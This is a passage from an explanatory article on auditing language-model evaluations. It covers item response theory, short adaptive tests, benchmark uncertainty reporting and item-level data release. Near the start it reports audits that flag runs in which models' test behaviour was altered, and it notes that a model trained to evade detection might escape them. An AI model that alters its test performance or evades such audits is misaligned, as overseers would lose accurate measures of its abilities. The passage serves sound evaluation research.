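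| Ability shift | Ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate | Flagged 84% of runs with caution on every item |
| Response fingerprint | Answers to 500 items with the same model's earlier answers | Identified 13 of 14 distinct models |

The first two audits together caught 94% to 97% of the runs with altered behaviour. Person fit alone has a 10% false-alarm rate, and adding a second test can only raise it. Each percentage for person fit comes from about 30 runs. Prompts caused the altered behaviour, so a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

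The fingerprint data also showed that one service had changed. Its answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those it gave two months earlier, compared with 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. A failure in an old report may therefore come from a version of the model that the company no longer offers.

These audits can show that a model's behaviour is unusual or has changed, but they do not identify a kind of question it gets wrong.

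### Why a short test can miss a narrow failure

A test can estimate a model's total score well without detecting its particular weaknesses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 40-item test could distinguish all but 41 of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The models in those 41 pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

Some of these differences are run noise, since each model answered only once. When the researchers reran the models, the answers typically changed on 2.8% of the items in the Do-Not-Answer benchmark and 25% in TruthfulQA. If the other six benchmarks resembled Do-Not-Answer, run noise would account for about 320 of the 1,052 differences. The rest would reflect differences that the models' ability estimates do not show.

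The invented model's trouble with negation would be easy to miss in the same way. Sound negation items make up 37 of the 997 items, so a random ten-item test would include none of them about two thirds of the time. The weakness also lowers the model's overall score by less than half a point, while a 25-item test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated TruthfulQA scores with a typical error of about 5 points.

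Choosing the most informative items can make this worse. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides up to 16 times as much information about ability as one with a discrimination of 0.5, so the test will rarely select items with low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues found that their 100-item adaptive tests of MMLU contained an average of 0.01 mislabeled items, compared with 0.75 in random tests. But the selection rule that excludes faulty items can also exclude sound items that reveal an unusual weakness. If models of every strength do badly on negation, for example, the negation items will have low discrimination and the test will rarely include them.

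A short test also uses IRT to predict the answers to the items it leaves out. The invented model got 26 of the 37 negation items right, but given its ability, IRT would predict 30.5 whether or not the model had trouble with negation.

A short test can still reduce the number of items needed to check for a failure the evaluator already suspects. Ten items with a discrimination of 2 and a success probability near 50% would estimate ability with a standard error of 1 / √10 = 0.32. If the negation items have a discrimination of 1, this error adds an uncertainty of about 1.4 right answers to the expected score, and z for the shortfall weakens only from −2.17 to −1.8. The evaluator could therefore replace the 960 ordinary items with ten well-chosen ones, as long as the model still answers all 37 negation items.

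### Which sources of error benchmarks report

Messing surveyed thirteen widely used evaluations to see which sources of variation their published uncertainty includes. Three are studies in which language models labelled text, and none of them reports a confidence interval or standard error. The other ten are benchmarks, including HELM (a broad suite of tests), ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles), Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model makes a similar comparison.

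| Benchmark | Sampling of items or votes | Prompt, temperature and reruns of the tested model | Choice of judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI | No | No | Not applicable |
| MT-Bench | No | No | No |
| HELM, Chatbot Arena | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard | Yes | No | No |
| AILuminate | Unclear | No | Partly |

Messing's main summary lists AILuminate as including item-sampling noise, but the more detailed survey does not list it that way. AILuminate's technical paper explains how to calculate bounds from the judges' error rates, but the benchmark's public leaderboard shows only a grade such as "Good".

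None of the thirteen includes prompt wording, temperature, reruns or interactions in its reported uncertainty. A reader who sees a confidence interval should assume that it covers only the choice of items unless the report says otherwise. Leaving out prompt wording can matter a great deal, as Messing's own results on MMLU showed. An interval for the total score is also of little use for judging a small slice of the benchmark.

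The survey covers uncertainty, so it does not record whether anyone audited the answer keys or counted the patterns they had tried. Trying many options and reporting only some can affect overall scores too. Messing cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would on average have been two standard errors too high.

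### Publishing the answer to every item

Readers could make many of the missing checks themselves if developers published each model's answer to each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should be the default. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses to about 160,000 items from 444 models. It stores the original question, the prompt the model received, the model's settings, its answer and the score.

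A total score can hide patterns like the one the researchers found in a task from the bAbI benchmark. The task is meant to test deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models did well on them, the groups matched the correct answers, as on Web of Lies. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" formed one group, and nearly all the "wolf" items formed another. Some models may have been choosing a plausible animal instead of reasoning from the facts given.

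The main objection to publishing the questions is contamination, since developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. The paper replies that publication also helps developers filter the questions out of their training data and helps outsiders check whether they did. This is a good answer to accidental contamination but a weaker one to deliberate cheating. The paper also suggests keeping some items private, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying publication.

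A second objection is that sharing the data takes work and money. Nobody has to rerun the models, because the answers already exist, but someone has to convert, check and upload the data. A shared format and conversion tools reduce that work. Maintaining a large archive is a continuing expense, and most of the benefit goes to people who did not supply the data.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve, and the paper covers it in less detail. Some benchmarks' licences restrict publication, and others depend on keeping test items secret. AILuminate's official test uses 12,000 private prompts, and ARC-AGI keeps 100 to 120 tasks private for each version. Publishing an evaluation based on a company's real customer requests could also reveal personal information.

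A benchmark that keeps its questions private can still publish the response matrix with item numbers and topic labels. Readers could then fit an IRT model, compare model families and correct for the number of labelled slices. An independent auditor with access to the questions would have to check the answer keys and test any explanation that the labels don't cover.

### Reading a claim that a model fails at something

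The table below sets out what different claims about a failure require. Its third column describes common practice, and some reports provide more.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What reports usually give | What a reader can infer if the check is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reliably fails this question | Several runs and a verified answer key | One run and the benchmark's original key | The model's answer did not match the key on one occasion |
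| The model does worse on this kind of question | A gap with an interval that includes item-sampling noise | Accuracy for each category, often with no interval | The model scored lower on these particular questions |
| The model does worse than its ability predicts | Item difficulties estimated from other models' answers | Total scores for several models | The questions may be hard for every model |
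| The fault lies in the model and not in the test | Experts' review of the questions, keys and scored answers, including some the model passed | A description of how the developers checked the questions originally | The model and the scoring disagree, and either could be wrong |
| A whole model family has the weakness | A comparison with equally able models from other families, allowing for related models | Average scores by developer | The families' scores differ, perhaps only because one family is stronger |
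| The weakness does not depend on the prompt or judge | The gap under several wordings and, for free-text answers, several judges | One prompt and one judge | The gap exists under that prompt and that judge |
| The pattern is not a product of searching | A count of every pattern tried and a threshold corrected for it | The most striking patterns | The pattern is a lead worth testing |
| The model will fail similar questions in future | New questions and a prediction fixed in advance | The questions that first suggested the pattern | The pattern describes the old test |
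| A particular feature causes the failures | Pairs of questions that differ only in that feature | Examples of errors and a plausible explanation | The feature accompanies the failures, but something else may cause them |
| The model does not have this weakness | Enough relevant questions to detect a weakness of a stated size | A high total score, sometimes from a short test | The model does well on average but may still have a narrow weakness |
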